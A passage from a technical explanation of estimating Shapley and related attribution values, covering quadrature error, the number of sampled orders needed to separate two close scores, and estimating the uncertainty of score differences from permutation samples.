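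The last two rows look good because the largest interaction has three members, which makes Simpson's rule exact. A researcher who suspects larger redundant groups needs more points on the curve or an estimator that doesn't rely on the rule. The midpoint would also do badly on such groups, as the AND and OR of ten elements showed.

These errors don't matter to someone who wants the removal scores themselves. If v is deterministic, 145 evaluations give those scores exactly, while 2,900 evaluations give only estimates of the Shapley values.

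Sampling error matters most when the researcher compares scores. In the example, A leads B by 1/2, and ten random orders are enough to make this gap twice its standard error. Now suppose that two elements have Shapley values of 0.11 and 0.10, and that each contributes either 0 or 1, independently of the other. The difference between their contributions has a standard deviation σ of about 0.43 per order. To make a gap d twice its standard error, the researcher needs about

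(2σ/d)²

orders, which is 7,500 here, or just over a million evaluations with 144 elements. With 20 orders, the standard error of the gap is about 0.1, ten times the gap itself, so which of the two elements ranks higher is almost a matter of chance.

The same formula applies to the choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. B's Shapley value is 1/6 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4, a difference of 1/12. With fewer than about 80 orders, or 11,400 evaluations, B's Shapley estimate is too uncertain to distinguish reliably from its Banzhaf value. A researcher with a smaller budget would do better to focus on reducing the sampling error than on choosing between the two averages.

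Estimates from the same sample often have correlated errors, so combining the separate standard errors of two scores can overstate or understate the uncertainty of their difference. With permutation sampling, one can estimate this uncertainty without extra evaluations by calculating the difference between the two elements' contributions in each order and measuring how much it varies across orders.
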